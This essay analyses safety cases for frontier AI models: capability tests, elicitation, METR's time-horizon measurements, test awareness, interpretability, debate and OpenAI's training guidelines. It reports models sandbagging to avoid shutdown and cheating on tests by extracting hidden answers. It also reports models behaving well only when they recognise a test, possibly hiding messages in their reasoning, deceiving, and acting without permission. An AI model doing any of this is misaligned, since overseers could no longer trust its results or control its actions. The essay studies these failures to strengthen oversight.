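Goemans and colleagues first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. The developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it has to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case and be ready to take the model offline. They record two defeaters for this part of the argument. Harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Withdrawing the model will not work at all if outsiders have already downloaded copies.

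For conventional attacks, the argument has four steps:

1. The developer lists threat models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker.
2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which testers can safely run and which should predict success in real attacks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, where the player has to find a secret string of characters hidden in a practice system.
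3. Experiments with people of each skill level establish which scores correspond to a non-expert and which to an apprentice.
4. Testers measure how well people perform with the model's help, and how well the model performs as an automated agent with its own tools. The claim stands if the scores stay below the apprentice level.

In the first step, developers focus on the easiest threats. If the model cannot help with those, it presumably cannot help with harder attacks either. This assumes that people and models find the same things hard, but a model might fail at something a beginner can do and still be very good at searching a million lines of code for a rare mistake. The list of threats may also be incomplete. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that people cannot list every danger from a system so unlike themselves. Goemans and colleagues call this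 kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for these safety cases.

The exercises are easy to score because the model either finds the string or does not. But every practice system has a vulnerability, whereas a real attacker may search for weeks without knowing whether one exists. Developers also have a commercial incentive to pick tasks the model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

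The hardest inference is that a model cannot solve tasks because it did not solve them in testing. Solving a task shows that the model has the ability, but it may fail only because the testers used it badly. Suppose that apprentices solve 20 of 50 tasks on average and the model solves 12. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for the model's success rate is 13% to 38%, with its upper end just below the apprentices' 40%. With better tools, the same model might solve 22 tasks, more than the apprentices' average. The interval does not account for this possibility because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling the tasks.

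Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues want testers to improve the instructions and tools, and train the model further on examples of the task, until more effort brings little gain. Independent reviewers should then read the records of individual runs. OpenAI has had outside groups test models both with and without safeguards, since a refusal could otherwise look like a lack of ability. Even so, a government might have a private collection of software weaknesses that is better for training than anything the testers have. A stricter limit allows for some of this. If the limit were half the apprentices' score, the developer could not have made the claim even when the model solved only 12 tasks.

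A model might also sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, for example to avoid being shut down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. Training a model further on successful solutions should reveal a hidden ability, but may not if the solutions suit the model poorly.

The only measurements in this argument are test scores. The argument relies on expert judgement to show that the threats were well chosen, that the exercises resemble real attacks, and that the elicitation was thorough.

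### How newer models have strained such claims

Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to an article in Transformer. A developer whose model scores this high can no longer cite a low score as evidence that the model cannot help build a weapon, though the high score does not show that it can. In the same article, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments, which claim that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm, would fail within a year.

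By 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely on a general inability argument for hacking. Its Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, and the company treated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, which requires additional safeguards. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, experts quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned whether the models were still below Critical. One wanted OpenAI to explain "how this threshold works". A test score will not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold if experts cannot tell even after a real attack.

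A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ratings and reviews the tests behind them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The biology rating still includes an inability claim, that the model has not reached Critical, but the evidence for it is mixed. The model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside tester, found both declines and improvements.

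Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The testers might instead have measured different skills. A safety case would have to establish which explanation is right, because low scores are not evidence of inability if the model underperformed deliberately.

Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It tested whether the model could time harmful actions strategically, but judged that the test had not drawn out the model's full ability. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result, and the company had no alternative test. Anthropic also had an AI model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. If such a check finds nothing, it supports 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the transcripts contain sandbagging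 that the checking model can recognise, but it sets no limit on sandbagging that the checking model would miss.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. For the earlier model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different results:

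| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. For example, the model included code in some intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software.

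METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much work the model can do honestly. In an inability argument, however, this is the least cautious choice, because it treats successful cheating as evidence that the model is less capable. Counting cheating as success probably overstates the model's ability, since finding the answer to a week-long task does not show that the model could have done the week's work. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval had an upper end of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

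METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it relies on the developer's data and on the assumption that the new model followed the trend.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. The two informally understood that OpenAI would review it only for confidential information, and METR says its conclusions did not change as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The evaluation would fall well short of the independent confidence-building that the UK nuclear regulator asks for.

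### When a model recognises a test

A test supports a claim about a system in use only if the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. For a pedestrian detector, the main concern is that the test images differ from real road scenes. A language model may also detect from the wording or setting of a task that it is being tested, and respond differently as a result.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of a model recognising it was being tested had become more common during an experimental training run. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The most direct sign is the model mentioning the test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model might recognise a test without writing so, and these observations therefore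 probably miss some cases.

Even modest awareness of being tested can make a good result much less informative. Suppose that, without such awareness, 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones would pass a test, making a safe model 19 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If one unsafe model in five recognises the test and behaves well because of it, 24% of unsafe models pass, and the ratio falls to about 4. If half of unsafe models do, it falls below 2.

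The danger also depends on which scenarios the model recognises as tests. A scenario that leaves the password to a nuclear plant within easy reach looks much more artificial than one that asks the model to tidy a spreadsheet. If a model recognises only 10% of the scenarios, but these include every one with an opportunity for serious harm, the results are no evidence of how it would behave when given such an opportunity in real use.

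Developers can make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. Anthropic wants tests that track how responses change over a conversation. Such tests would be more like ordinary use, though a model might still find clues that it is being tested.

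METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Littlewood and Wright found the same effect in their calculations. A long run of successful trials raised the probability that the test oracle was broken, and so reduced confidence.

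Bad test results are still useful evidence when a model can recognise tests and hide its faults. Such a model might pass a test it should fail, but it has no obvious reason to make itself look less safe than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go ahead with tasks without permission. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems on both problems in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

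### Interpretability and debate

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a network. Knowing how a model produces its answers could help predict what it will do outside the tests. Compact proofs show that this knowledge can support a guarantee, but so far only for very small networks.

Researchers might find a pattern of activity inside a large model that appears when the model writes something false. To find out how reliable the pattern is, they have to check it on examples where they know whether the model was lying. A pattern that appears in 99% of the lies they instructed the model to tell may still be absent from lies it tells for other reasons. The finding is therefore mostly test evidence, even though it comes from measuring activity inside the network. It can still add a lot to a safety case. A model may stop writing about deception without losing the internal pattern,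 so a test of its internal activity and a test of its answers are less likely to fail together.

Findings about how a model works may also not hold beyond the tasks tested. Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 might hide coded messages in its chain of thought. Training on paraphrased versions of the reasoning caused no loss of performance, which suggests that the exact wording carried nothing important. But the test used mathematics competition problems, and Mowshowitz objects that a model would have nothing to hide when solving them.

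Theory about the training method is another possible source of analytical evidence. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. If one system presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, too many for the judge to check, its opponent can point to a wrong step, and the judge has to check only that one. If an opponent can always attack false claims this way, the best way to win is to be honest.

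The sketch concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

- Training has made the system good at debate.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theory can help most with the second claim, but only under assumptions about the players and the judge that may not hold. An opponent might know that a calculation is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, and the judge might be mistaken about the step. The first and third claims concern what training did to a particular network, so they need tests or a much better theory of training. The fourth depends on the work the system does. If 99.9% of results are honest and the system produces 1,000 a day, about one a day will be false. That may be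 tolerable in routine experiments, but not if a single false result could disable a safeguard. The institute's researchers present the sketch as a list of problems to solve, and no developer could use it as finished evidence today.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about release, but a model can do damage before then. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in established industries a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until it is taken out of service. OpenAI moved some way towards this practice on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. It called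 full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI divides its guidelines into technical safeguards, operations and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises some of the technical measures, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* some of the operational ones. Measures like these would produce mostly test and process evidence:

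| Measure | What it could support |
|---|---|
| AI agents and people review the training data | Training did not reward cheating |
| Developers track how often a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block progress | Test results are informative about use |
| Automated graders cannot see the model's chain of thought | Training did not teach the model to disguise its reasoning |
| Developers store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them | Investigations rest on complete records |
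| Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run | People with authority have looked for problems |

The evidence for monitoring and containment would come mainly from tests in which models or people try to defeat these safeguards, and neither safeguard requires a proof.

The threshold for recognising tests could become unreliable if developers respond to a high reading by training the model until the reading falls. The model may only have learned to stop mentioning that it recognises the test. Hiding the chain of thought from the graders reduces this risk, but developers also have to avoid choosing training methods just because they lower the reading.

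Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines as a good aspirational list, but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Like MIRI, he worries that a list of known risks will omit others. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is still evidence against the claim that the model is trustworthy.

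The guidelines are also mostly a list of practices. A safety case would have to state what level of risk is acceptable and explain why these practices achieve it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or public release. The quality of the reviews also depends on the people who carry them out. One reviewer of the Nimrod safety case supported it without reading the reports. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that specific rules were not enough without a change of culture.

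Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which are similar to safety cases. They are due every three to six months and set out threat models, evidence, safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the underlying policy at any time.

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of its alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the insides of its models. Apollo Research will assess four claims about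 subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developers:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Developers would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI can detect only half of all attempts, a record with no detected attempts is much weaker evidence than it looks. If Apollo rejects the fourth claim, it should also lower its confidence in the third.

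Critics object that the assessors will see too little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access as employees, but the agreements cover short projects with a fixed scope. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide information. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence supporting them, but Apollo may then explain how this affects its conclusions.

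OpenAI has since proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability limits. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous through such reasoning without reaching the limit at which its developer would have to present a safety case.
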